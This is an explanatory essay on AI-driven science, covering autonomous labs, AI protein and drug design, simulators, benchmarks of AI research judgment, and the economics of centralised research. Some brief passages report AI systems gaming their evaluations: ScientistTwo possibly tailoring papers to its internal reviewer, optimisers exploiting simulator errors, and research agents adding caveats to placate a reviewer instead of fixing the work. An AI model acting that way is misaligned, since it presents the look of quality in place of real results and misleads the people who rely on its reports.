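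In September 2026, Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) that King's group had updated Eve with language models and automated reasoning. The researchers gave the system information on the yeast genome, yeast metabolism and earlier studies. It identified questions worth asking, recommended experiments, evaluated the results and revised its ideas. King is quoted as saying that people are still essential for setting research priorities, interpreting the wider significance of results and providing ethical oversight. The university's announcement includes no measurements of the system's speed or reliability.

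OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks have published much more detail about a project that used GPT-5 to make a laboratory process cheaper. The process, cell-free protein synthesis, makes proteins in a mixture containing the contents of broken-up cells instead of in living cells. The best recipe is hard to find because the mixture has many ingredients that affect one another.

Smith, Wong and colleagues describe each step in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 chose what to put in each well of the plastic plates. Each plate had 384 small wells, enough to test 78 recipes four times each and leave room for controls. Software rejected any design that the robots could not carry out. The robots then filled the wells, kept the plates warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured how much of a green fluorescent protein each well had made. GPT-5 received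 the data, wrote notes on what it had learned and designed the next plates.

The project tested about 36,000 recipes in six months, most of them in six large rounds. Running that many 20-hour reactions one at a time would have taken about 82 years. The cheapest recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 percent less than the best published recipe's $698, and produced 27 percent more protein per liter. These prices cover the reaction ingredients but not the robots, the staff or the testing of thousands of worse recipes.

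OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that repeating experiments is the bottleneck in much of the life sciences, and that autonomous laboratories are built to remove it. The bottleneck remained in this study, where a round of experiments took a month on average even though the reaction took less than a day. Biology therefore accounts for little of the delay. Most of the time probably went on robot time, supplies and repairs to the process. A better laboratory could shorten these delays, and the last three rounds were already faster, taking two months in total.

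People did more of the work than the word "autonomous" suggests. They prepared the ingredients, loaded and unloaded the machines, and wrote all the protocols for the robots. After GPT-5 wrote in its notes that identical wells differed too much, staff changed the stock solutions so the robots could dispense them more accurately. They also bought new ingredients that GPT-5 requested and ran by hand the small-tube tests that produced the $422 figure.

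Before the fourth round, people also improved the DNA and the cell extract. They gave GPT-5 internet access, more detailed data and a preprint describing the recipe it was meant to beat. Performance then jumped, but nobody can tell how much each change contributed because they were all made at once. GPT-5 had already suggested several of the preprint's important ingredients before it was given the preprint, but the final recipe still drew partly on a competing group's published work.

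GPT-5 made few serious design errors, spoiling only two of 480 plates. The bigger doubt is how widely the result applies. When the team used one of the best recipes to make 12 other proteins, a standard test clearly showed only six of them and a second test detected nine. The search found a good recipe for one protein, but others may need their own searches.

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, works on solid materials, such as those used in batteries. Its robots mix powders, bake them, examine the products with X-rays and, in battery tests, measure how well ions move through the material. An AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next experiments. The lab works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026).

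The laboratory's robots work alone at night, but they can't always recover by themselves when a rack jams or a sample spills. When they can't, the system alerts a graduate student, who can log in remotely, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem. People also decide what the laboratory should investigate.

The laboratory's best-known result shows why running experiments faster doesn't always produce knowledge faster. In 2023, its researchers reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials within days. Other scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction. To show that a material is new, researchers must interpret the X-ray data correctly and compare the material with those chemists have already made. This took outsiders much longer than the experiments had taken the robots.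 As with the Yang–Mills proof, people outside the organization that announced the result found the weakness.

### From a protein that binds to a drug that works

Many drugs work by binding to a protein in the body, so designing a molecule that binds to one is often an early step toward a drug. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported on November 24, 2026, that the company's general-purpose models could design such molecules using reasoning and code, and that laboratory tests had found evidence of binding for five targets.

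According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins, and specialized models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9 percent) bound their target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized protein-design model, reported 19 percent, but the comparison is rough because the rates come from separate experiments.

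Changing an existing protein was easier. GPT models rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound. The models also redesigned pieces of five therapeutic antibodies, and 179 of the 272 new versions still bound.

A success rate of 11 percent is useful when tests are cheap. If the designs succeed independently, testing 20 gives about a 90 percent chance that at least one binds, and a laboratory can test them all together. Drugs entering human trials have a similar success rate, but testing each one costs far more. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, a review, reports that about 7.9 percent of these drugs win approval and that clinical development takes a median of 8.3 years. A company would have to start trials of 28 such drugs for the same 90 percent chance of at least one approval.

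Binding also leaves most of the medical questions open. The protein has to reach the right part of the body, last long enough to act and do little harm elsewhere. The target has to matter for the disease too, or a drug can block it perfectly and leave patients just as ill.

Clinical trials test a drug in stages. Phase 1 checks safety and dose, usually in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 checks up to several hundred patients for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 tests it in hundreds or thousands.

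So far, AI seems to have helped most with Phase 1 clinical trials. Jayatunga and colleagues looked at 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015, all from AI-focused biotechnology companies. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of the 24 compounds with Phase 1 results had succeeded, but only four of the ten with Phase 2 results had, which is about average for the industry.

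*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation. Phase 1 mainly tests whether the molecule behaves well in the body, and AI has become good at designing such molecules. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps the patient, and a well-designed molecule can still fail that test if scientists have misunderstood the disease.

The Phase 1 results may reflect the choice of projects rather than the use of AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* summarizes an argument by Bender and colleagues that most AI programs have worked on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems were less likely anyway. The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. *Redefining drug discovery* gives a historical Phase 1 success rate of 40 to 65 percent, whereas the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says that about 70 percent of drugs move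 on from that phase. The AI programs' result of 21 out of 24 is a much smaller improvement over the FDA's figure.

The samples are too small to support firm conclusions. With four successes in ten, the true Phase 2 success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. Even if the Phase 1 advantage is real, it adds little to the overall success rate by itself. On the FDA's figures for each phase, roughly 6 percent of drugs get through all three, and raising only the Phase 1 rate to that of the AI compounds would increase this to about 8 percent.

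By October 2026, no drug discovered or designed with AI had full FDA approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The amount AI contributed differs considerably among three of the most advanced candidates.

| Drug | Condition | What AI contributed | Stage in November 2026 | Next result expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Psoriasis | Machine learning and physics simulations helped assess more than 13,000 compounds | FDA review | Early 2027 |
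| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | AI improved an antibody's binding and staying time in the body | Phase 3 | Late 2028 to early 2029 |
| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Scarring of the lungs | Generative AI proposed both the target and the molecule | Phase 3 | October 2029 |

In zasocitinib's two main trials, about 70 percent of patients taking the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on placebo. But it acts on a target that researchers already knew, and the research chief of Nimbus, which discovered the drug, rejects the description "first AI-approved drug".

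Rentosertib is a better test of what AI can do in medicine because AI also chose the target. In a Phase 2a trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 milliliters over 12 weeks in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 milliliters in those on placebo. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small and short. The Phase 3 trial will treat about 320 patients for a year.

Its history also shows the bottleneck in practice. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that it took about 18 months to get from finding the target to refining the molecule, instead of the usual four to five years. Human trials began in 2021, and the Phase 3 results should arrive eight years later. Excluding the safety tests between discovery and human trials, AI made discovery three times faster but shortened the total time to Phase 3 results by only about a quarter.

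Other candidates have already failed. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion's drug REC-994 showed limited efficacy, and that BenevolentAI cut 30 percent of its workforce after its lead drug disappointed. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, adds that a drug for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics identified with AI did not get past an early trial. These cases show that biotechnology companies still have to test drugs in patients to find out whether they work. They don't show that AI makes drugs worse, because most drugs fail.

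### When can a simulation replace an experiment?

A laboratory could avoid the bottleneck of physical experiments by testing ideas on a computer. Weather forecasters have to work this way because they can't run controlled experiments on the weather. They know the physical laws that govern air and water, and they get vast amounts of data from satellites and weather stations. They can also compare every forecast with the actual weather within days, so they soon learn where their models go wrong.

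Medical predictions can't be checked as quickly or as often as weather forecasts. It may take years to find out whether a model correctly predicted that a drug would help patients, and the result covers only that drug. Jayatunga and colleagues could find only ten AI-discovered drugs with Phase 2 results, over a period in which weather forecasters made thousands of daily predictions. Conventional drugs provide many more examples, but they involve different molecules and often different diseases.

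Whole cells are also hard to simulate. A cell contains thousands of kinds of molecules that affect one another in ways scientists don't fully understand. Hebenstreit and colleagues explain that predicting how a cell will behave requires comprehensive data on how it responds when researchers disturb it in many different ways. Researchers must run those experiments before they can make such predictions. Published papers are of limited help because they often leave out failed experiments and details of how the work was done.

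Simulation works better for a single molecule, because physics and existing measurements account for more of the relevant behavior. AlphaFold's predictions have let some researchers skip experiments, and Nimbus used simulation to help sort through 13,000 compounds in the search that led to zasocitinib. But Takeda still had to test the chosen compound in patients to show that it cleared their skin.

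Even an imperfect simulator can eliminate most laboratory tests if the laboratory uses it to choose which candidates to test. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates work, and the simulator selects eight of these along with 99 that don't. The laboratory then tests 107 candidates instead of 1,000 and still finds eight of the ten. Those 107 tests are still necessary because more than nine in ten of the selected candidates fail.

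If AI searches for the design with the best simulated score, the design it finds may owe that score to an error in the simulator, much as ScientistTwo may have tailored its papers to its internal reviewer. The laboratory therefore needs to run regular experiments on the highest-scoring designs and correct the simulator when they perform worse than predicted.

OpenAI's protein tests show that computed scores can track laboratory results only loosely. On MotifBench, which tests whether designs hold a required structural feature in place, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded with 43.7 percent of its designs, against 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion. 凤凰网 notes that this computer evaluation still needs experimental confirmation. GPT-6.2 scored only slightly below RFdiffusion on the computer, but its laboratory success rate was little more than half the one in the RFdiffusion paper. The two kinds of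 test measure different things, so their results shouldn't be expected to match, but a controller that relied on the computed score would have had little information about laboratory success.

A field's first decade of robot experiments may be more useful for making a simulator possible than for any single result. The Protein Data Bank made AlphaFold possible in a similar way. Companies that simulate consumers also need real-world data, because they have to check the simulations against what real people buy.

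### Who gains when experiments are the bottleneck?

Slow experiments weaken the claim that AI will soon make one controller enormously productive, but they don't refute the case for centralized innovation, because they slow the controller's rivals too. Cells divide at the same rate whoever runs the experiment. The rentosertib trial treats each patient for a year, and it would take just as long if Insilico owned every other drug company.

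Some delays, however, come from institutions and may affect the two arrangements differently. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spent only about six hours on it per round. A controller could pass results straight from one of its laboratories to another, but competing groups can already do much the same by posting preprints, as GPT-5's use of one showed. A state could also shorten ethics approval, which takes 50 to 138 days on average, but patients might not benefit if the body running the experiments also judged whether they were acceptable.

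Centralization has a larger advantage if experiments cost much less in large laboratories than in small ones. Robot laboratories need expensive equipment and a lot of work to set up, and an isolated small project may never recover those costs. Suppose a robot laboratory has fixed costs of $10 million a year and uses $20 of materials per test. Each test would cost $120 at 100,000 tests a year, $22 at five million, and $21 at ten million.

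In this example, scale matters greatly at first and then hardly at all. If a field needed ten million tests a year, splitting them between two rival laboratories would cost only about 5 percent more per test than running them all in one. Merging the laboratories would save more if equipment were a bigger part of the cost. But Smith and colleagues report that materials account for most of the cost of experiments in autonomous laboratories, and total spending on materials rises with every test.

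Firms can also share a large laboratory without sharing an owner. OpenAI used Ginkgo's cloud laboratory, which accepts experiments from scientists elsewhere over the internet, so it did not have to build its own. But when the laboratory was busy, some of GPT-5's plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours instead of 20. A single controller would also have queues, but it could run its most important experiments first. Competing customers would have to rely on the laboratory's owner to treat them fairly, and if only one such laboratory existed, its owner would have considerable power over all of them.

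Pooled data may give a controller a more lasting advantage. From the fourth round, GPT-5 received ingredient batch numbers, records of dispensing errors and actual incubation times. Scientific papers seldom include these details. If one organization ran 100 similar laboratories, it could record them all in the same format and use them to train a better simulator than any single laboratory could. Rivals would have to agree on a format and find a way to pool their records without exposing them, as some drug companies have begun to do with protein structures.

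Experiments on people are much harder to concentrate in one place. Rentosertib's Phase 2a trial needed 21 sites in China to treat 71 patients, according to *Redefining drug discovery*. AIAIAI.FYI lists 47 centers for the Phase 3 trial. More computing power would not bring those patients to one building, and they can refuse to take part.

A controller might still use scarce patients more efficiently. If five companies each test a drug on 100 patients and compare it with their own placebo group of 100, they need 1,000 patients. One trial with a shared placebo group needs 600. For a rare disease, that difference could decide whether all five drugs can be tested. Rival companies can organize shared trials too, although each has to accept that the trial may show its drug to be worse than a competitor's.

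But whoever controlled scattered trials would still face Hayek's problem of local knowledge. A doctor with seven trial patients may notice that one of them sleeps better or has stopped taking the pills, and the official form may have no place for either observation. AI could read her free-text notes and ask her questions, which would help if she thought the observations worth mentioning. If the sponsor wasn't interested in the patient who slept better, she could suggest a new study to another company, but only if another company existed.

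## Can AI judge what is worth discovering?

A doctor who decides that one patient's better sleep deserves a study makes a judgment that faster robots can't make for her. Research requires several such judgments, and some are much easier to check than others. A researcher often learns within days whether she picked a good next experiment, but it may take decades to find out whether she picked a good question. If her work leads to a product, the product's value also depends on what other people want.

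*TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) compares choosing a research question to picking a mountain, and choosing experiments to deciding how to climb it. AI systems have become good at choosing experiments, at least when someone has set the question and supplied a way to score the results. There is much less evidence that they can choose good questions, and it is still unclear whether they can tell what people will want.

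### Which experiment to run next

Most tests of AI researchers combine choosing experiments with programming, so a system can fail because of faulty code rather than a bad idea. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two skills. The AI under test can only describe experiments and read the results. Another AI, the same one in every test, writes and runs the code and reports back, without knowing whether it is working for a person or a machine.

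The test has eight tasks from AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. Each run has 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI, to reach the best possible score. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid the experts to read up on the field beforehand and barred them from using AI to design experiments. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard.

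The main measure is computing time. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score and the AI reached it in 20, the AI would have a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, or about 17 hours instead of 40. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs, including their pay.

The comparison disadvantaged the AI by setting the average of several runs against the best human attempt. But results varied so much between tasks that the true multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that, so AI has quickly become cheaper at matching an expert's result. Its ability to surpass that result has improved more slowly, with the models' final scores relative to the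 expert's doubling only every 14.6 months and no sign of acceleration.

Better choices would matter most where experiments are slow. In the earlier example of a 100-day project, making the thinking 100 times faster left 40 days of experiments. If better choices also cut the experimental time by a factor of 2.3, the project would take about 18 days. But nobody has shown that experiments on cells or patients would see the same saving, and TasteVal's tasks are unusually convenient because scoring typically takes less than ten minutes and the score is a reliable guide to success.

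In most research, nobody supplies such a score. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score and its definition from the AI, and the multiplier of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. The experts had worked with the score visible, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with experts working without it.

The models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled its guess about the hidden data. The even older Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, and those tests often predicted the real score poorly. A controller without market prices would also have to build its own tests, and they could turn out like either model's.

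The transcripts also show that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it had less protection than the best human researchers against mistaking luck for progress. Those researchers began by measuring how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation.

Jaffe and Sherburn also used an AI to sort 540 of the models' submissions by originality. Some followed a known recipe, many combined published methods, and a few changed a method's structure. None contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any human submission, so this isn't evidence that people are more inventive under these conditions. The result may only show that 40 hours of computing on a fixed problem rewards carefully combining known methods.

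Money can buy some of this judgment. The multiplier of Opus 5.0 rose as Jaffe and Sherburn let it reason more. The most demanding setting, which kept it thinking while experiments ran, cost 53 percent more than its previous best setting and made it about 1.4 times as efficient, though the uncertainty range includes no gain. A rich controller could pay for this, but so could any rival with access to the same model.

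AI can also reduce the number of experiments needed by predicting their results. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the results of earlier experiments from the same run, and asked them to predict the next score. The best models have closed about half the gap between a naive forecast, which assumes the score won't change, and the most accurate forecast that random variation allows. This helps answer Hayek's point that some facts stay unknown until somebody tries, but only for small variations on experiments whose results are already on record.

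### Which question to pursue

TasteVal leaves out the choice of problem. The six-day test that Gusev and Bernal Neira describe, from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), came closer to covering it. The agents received the central questions of two unpublished papers, and those papers' authors graded the results.

The agents' first ideas were reasonable and closely resembled the directions the authors had taken. But the agents tried those ideas on small, artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were poor. Both abandoned their most ambitious targets within ten hours and finished with more than half of their $3,000 model budget unspent. Their own AI reviewer never recommended accepting their drafts in dozens of rounds of review. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of changing the research.

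So the agents had access to fairly good criticism but didn't use it to decide whether the question had been answered. The authors knew they were grading an AI and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a small sample, though repeating one of the projects with an OpenAI model produced nearly all the same failures. Both models are older than Opus 5.5, and a newer model might do better.

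In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. They had experienced researchers score the proposals to establish the right answer. Before any discussion, the researchers agreed on the better proposal only 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent after the researchers talked in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgments held with strong confidence.

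The final test uses 92 pairs with a clear gap in score. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred answer 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose that answer 60 percent of the time, and most others did little better than chance. With so few pairs, each model's result could be off by about ten percentage points.

The low agreement among the researchers may matter more than the models' scores. An AI can learn to match expert opinion only where experts agree. TASTE also can't show whether the preferred proposals would have led to better research, since nobody carried them out. A controller that trained its AI on such judgments would automate one group's preferences, and another equally qualified group might have ranked the proposals differently.

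In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) let an AI agent choose the research question. In each of five runs, the agent listed recent technologies, looked for problems in other fields that they might help solve, and wrote 15 to 17 candidate questions. It discarded some because data was missing or earlier work was too similar, scored the candidates on qualities such as impact and novelty, and sent its top five to another model for criticism. It then carried out the study on a laptop and wrote a paper, with no research advice from people.

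One paper was about whether satellite data could detect a year's change in tree cover, and another was about how best to find small wetlands on a map. Four of the five papers used the same kind of satellite data, although no run had access to the others.

Only AI reviewers have judged the papers so far. They rated most of them at or near conference workshop level, with high scores for correctness and low scores for novelty and generality. In 19 of 20 reviews, they found the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. The agents could therefore do sound work on their own questions, but they tended to choose questions whose answers would not be very surprising.

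Fujimura's development runs tell us more about who controls the research. When the instructions specified computer science as the field, the agents mostly studied computer systems and AI tools. In one run, seven of 15 candidate questions were about topics such as storage and compression, which were among the limits Fujimura had placed on the run. He then removed the field and added a sentence suggesting societal problems that open data could help with, and 14 of the next 15 candidates were about society or the environment. This was not a controlled experiment, because he changed other instructions at the same time, but it suggests that whoever writes a sentence or two of the initial instructions can largely decide what kind of research gets done, even when the AI chooses every question.

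### Solved problems and understanding

In September 2026, mathematicians argued publicly about what makes a question worth answering. Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to companies using such problems as a benchmark. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

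The number of famous problems solved used to be a good proxy for how much mathematicians understand. When people had to solve them, a solution was a sign that somebody had found a new idea, which others could then simplify, teach and use elsewhere. An AI can deliver the solution before anyone has done this work, and a company that wants to announce results quickly has little reason to wait for it. The number solved then stops being a good measure of understanding. Branwen describes the same weakness in company measures such as the number of daily users.

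Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) reports that more than 7,000 people signed that statement within a week. One response is by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, who thinks the objections will age badly. He argues that standards of understanding have always changed. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry, already runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. People may have to work together to interpret what AI produces, as they did with that proof.

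Nguyen's reply is a reasonable view of what may eventually happen, but it depends on someone doing the interpreting. A company competing to announce theorems doesn't have to pay for that work, and a controller wouldn't have to either unless understanding was one of its aims.

Timothy Gowers, another Fields medalist, agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), he explains that some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so, while others mainly want understanding and value problems because they lead to it. He thinks this variety has been good for mathematics so far, and worries that the declaration treats one temperament as the right one. If mathematicians can't agree on what their subject is for, a controller would have to decide for them or deliberately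 fund people who disagree.

Competition doesn't guarantee good judgment either. In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, Pachter (2026) accepts the medalists' criticism of the companies but argues that mathematicians themselves do not act on the goal of understanding. If they did, he writes, they would have taken better care of students and ideas.

Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know, so they can't ask for answers and leave the explanations to someone else. If he is right, a controller that collected theorems without understanding them would gradually get worse at choosing what to prove next.

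An AI that understood its own proofs could in principle choose problems for the controller. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told The Washington Post (2026) in June that he works on a problem as part of a broader program, whereas the models "don't have broader agendas". The results of the following autumn don't contradict him, since people had long since identified the most famous of the problems involved.

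In The Star's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026), the mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid also says that the key step in research is often finding the big motivating question, and that mathematicians tend to value a result by the questions it raises. They can be disappointed when a conjecture turns out a certain way, because it leaves nothing more to investigate. A proof checker tests only whether a proof is valid, so it would accept that result as readily as one that opened a new field.

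### How much is judgment worth?

If AI makes experiments and calculations cheap while judgment stays scarce, judgment will limit how much a laboratory can do. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, models this with a leader who has judgment *C* and one unit of attention to divide among projects. The leader's staff or machines supply execution, which covers tasks such as running experiments, collecting data and writing code. A project with execution *E* and a share *t* of the leader's attention produces

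*E*^*β* × (*Ct*)^(1−*β*)

where *β*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of execution. The leader does best by dividing attention in proportion to each project's execution. Adding up the projects then gives the laboratory's output,

*C*^(1−*β*) × *X*^*β*

where *X* is total execution. Fourie's benchmark for *β* is 0.6, but his forecasts allow anything from 0.4 to 0.8.

| Change | Output if *β* = 0.4 | Output if *β* = 0.6 | Output if *β* = 0.8 |
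|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the execution | 2.5 times | 4.0 times | 6.3 times |
| 100 times the execution | 6.3 times | 15.8 times | 39.8 times |
| 10 times the execution and 10 times the judgment | 10 times | 10 times | 10 times |

At the benchmark, ten times the execution gives only about four times the output, because the leader's attention is spread more thinly. A controller that relies on one person's judgment therefore loses output. If 100 equally good leaders divide the same execution among themselves, they produce about 6.3 times (100^0.4) as much as one leader who directs all of it. The controller could avoid this loss by employing all 100 and letting them decide, but it would then give up much of its control.

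Automated judgment would remove the penalty. In the formula, ten copies of a leader have the same effect as one leader with ten times the judgment. A controller could therefore copy its AI leader along with its AI staff, and output would grow in step with both. This supports Patel's picture of a firm that copies its chief executive. But in the model, ten rival laboratories with the same total judgment and execution as one giant firm would produce just as much, unless they repeated one another's work.

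The formula also treats judgment as a single quantity, as if everybody agreed on which output was better. But a controller's AI leader could be excellent at choosing experiments and mediocre at choosing questions. That controller would not have one value of *C*, and multiplying the execution would mostly produce more answers to mediocre questions.

Fourie treats the leader's judgment as fixed, but warns that automation might erode it if people learn judgment by carrying out the work themselves. The medalists have a similar worry, because years of training in many fields have taught people to formulate new questions as well as produce answers. A controller that saved money by dropping junior researchers could find a generation later that it had nobody who could question its AI's choices.

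The model hasn't yet been confirmed by data. Its main prediction is that research teams grow as AI makes execution cheaper, then shrink as AI takes over their members' tasks. Fourie found no detectable effect on team size through 2025, which he attributes to researchers having only just started to use AI agents. The fourfold figure is best read as an illustration of the effect scarce judgment could have.

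Judgment may well become more valuable as AI improves, but a November 2024 paper that appears to show this directly is not evidence for it. The paper, by Aidan Toner-Rodgers of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that an AI tool for discovering materials most helped scientists who were good at judging its suggestions. After an internal review in May 2025, MIT concluded that it "has no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", according to an editor's note to Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025).

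### Can a model stand in for customers?

A scientifically good question can still lead to a product nobody buys. Firms usually learn whether people will buy a product by asking them or by trying to sell it. A controller might prefer to prompt a language model to answer as a 40-year-old nurse or a retired farmer, repeat this for thousands of invented people, and count how many would buy.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Tastes without distinction* that market research companies already offer synthetic survey panels of this kind. They describe language models as remarkable but inconsistent at repeating public attitudes, and say it is still unclear how well the models can approximate cultural taste. They also warn that answers written by language models are contaminating ordinary surveys. This could make the simulations harder to check, because some of the survey respondents assumed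 to be human may also be AI.

The usual check is the correlation between simulated and real respondents' answers, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. But a high correlation can hide the most important mistake. Suppose ten products have true popularity scores of 1 through 10, and a simulated panel gets nine of them right but gives the best seller a 5. The correlation is still about 0.85, although the panel has missed the product a firm would most want to find.

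The Sony Walkman shows a deeper problem. Sony surveyed real people and got discouraging answers, so a simulation that reproduced those answers perfectly would also have counted against making the Walkman. To do better than the survey, a model would have to predict what people would do after seeing the product in use, which the respondents themselves could not predict.

A language model might be able to predict demand for some new products. It has learned from a great deal of writing about how people behave, and could notice that people like to have music with them and put up with inconvenience to get it. Its predictions should be most reliable for small changes to familiar goods, such as a new flavor of toothpaste, because many similar products have already succeeded or failed. The Walkman had fewer close precedents, and people had to get used to listening in public before anyone could measure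 how much they enjoyed it.

Researchers could test the limits of such predictions by having a model forecast sales of products launched after its training data ended, so that the data could not reveal which ones sold. The test would have to include products that failed. Researchers should compare the forecasts with purchases, because comparing them with surveys would reward the model for repeating mistakes like the one in Sony's. Even then, the test would cover only products that someone had decided to launch.

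A controller with cheap AI labor could also make small batches of many odd products and see which ones sold. These trials would probably be a better guide than any simulation. But if the controller were the only seller, a purchase would show only that people preferred its product to going without. Sony's buyers could have chosen another company's tape recorder, so their purchases were better evidence of what they wanted.

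### Good judgment by whose standards?

Every test of AI judgment needs someone to decide what counts as a good choice. Jaffe and Sherburn supplied a score, Baig and colleagues used the opinions of safety researchers, and Fujimura wrote a sentence directing his agents toward societal problems. A single controller of research in a field would have the power to stop other people from using a different standard, which none of these researchers had.

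Suppose a state puts an AI in charge of all its medical research and asks it to keep as many people as possible in work. The AI might correctly conclude that a treatment for back pain would do more for employment than one for a disease that mostly affects people over 80. Its judgment would be excellent by the state's standard, because it would choose the right experiments, waste little money and meet its target. A more capable AI would only pursue that standard more effectively. The older patients would think it had chosen badly, and they would have no other laboratory to ask for a treatment.

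## Would one controller search as widely as many rivals?

A second laboratory would help those patients only if it judged projects differently from the first. How widely an economy searches therefore depends on how many people or machines can approve a project, and on how much their judgments differ.

### How many judges have to agree?

Anyone who evaluates projects will sometimes reject a good one or accept a bad one. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared two ways of combining several people's judgments. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level, so any judge can stop it. In a polyarchy, any one judge can approve it, as when an inventor goes from investor to investor until one says yes.

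Suppose five judges, deciding independently, each accept a good project with probability 0.6 and a bad one with probability 0.2. A polyarchy rejects a project only if all five judges reject it, so the chance of approval is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99 percent, for a good project and 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent, for a bad one.

| Rule | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All five must approve | 8% | 0.03% |
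| At least three must approve | 68% | 6% |
| At least two must approve | 91% | 26% |
| Any one can approve | 99% | 67% |
| Five judges who think alike, under any rule | 60% | 20% |

The rows that require two or three votes describe committees, which Sah and Stiglitz (1988) added in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*. They also accounted for the cost of evaluating projects and worked out how much agreement a committee should require. In this example, a committee that needs three votes makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single judge. When all five judges think alike, having more than one doesn't reduce either kind of error.

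A polyarchy also funds many more bad projects. If 20 of 100 projects are good, five judges who think alike accept 12 good projects and 16 bad ones, while the polyarchy accepts about 20 good and 54 bad. If a good project earns $10 million and a bad one loses $3 million, the extra projects the polyarchy accepts lose about $35 million overall. If automation cuts the loss on a bad project to $300,000, those extra projects gain about $67 million, provided somebody stops the bad ones early.

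Automation has made some research failures cheap. Google's ScientistTwo spent about $3,800 on a typical machine-learning problem, so it makes sense to let almost anyone start such a project. A failed Phase 3 trial is still very expensive and may harm patients. A sensible system would therefore let any one judge approve an early experiment but require several approvals before a large trial.

The same arithmetic would apply if one controller gave five departments their own budgets and let each approve projects alone. But the controller would have to refrain from overruling them, and the five department heads would owe their jobs to the same people. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers varies more over time in a more centralized system, partly because a very capable person at the top improves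 many appointments. A poor one can presumably do as much damage. The quality of a controller's search might therefore change greatly from one decade to the next.

### Frey's historical case

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian at Oxford, thinks history shows that exploration needs decentralization. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, Frey (2025) points out that the Soviet Union launched Sputnik and sent Yuri Gagarin into space, but collapsed as the computer revolution took off. The state controlled innovation at Zelenograd, the Soviet counterpart to Silicon Valley, and left little room for independent experiments. Frey adds that Soviet planners could manage standardized production, but when technology was uncertain, they had no benchmarks for judging a factory's performance.

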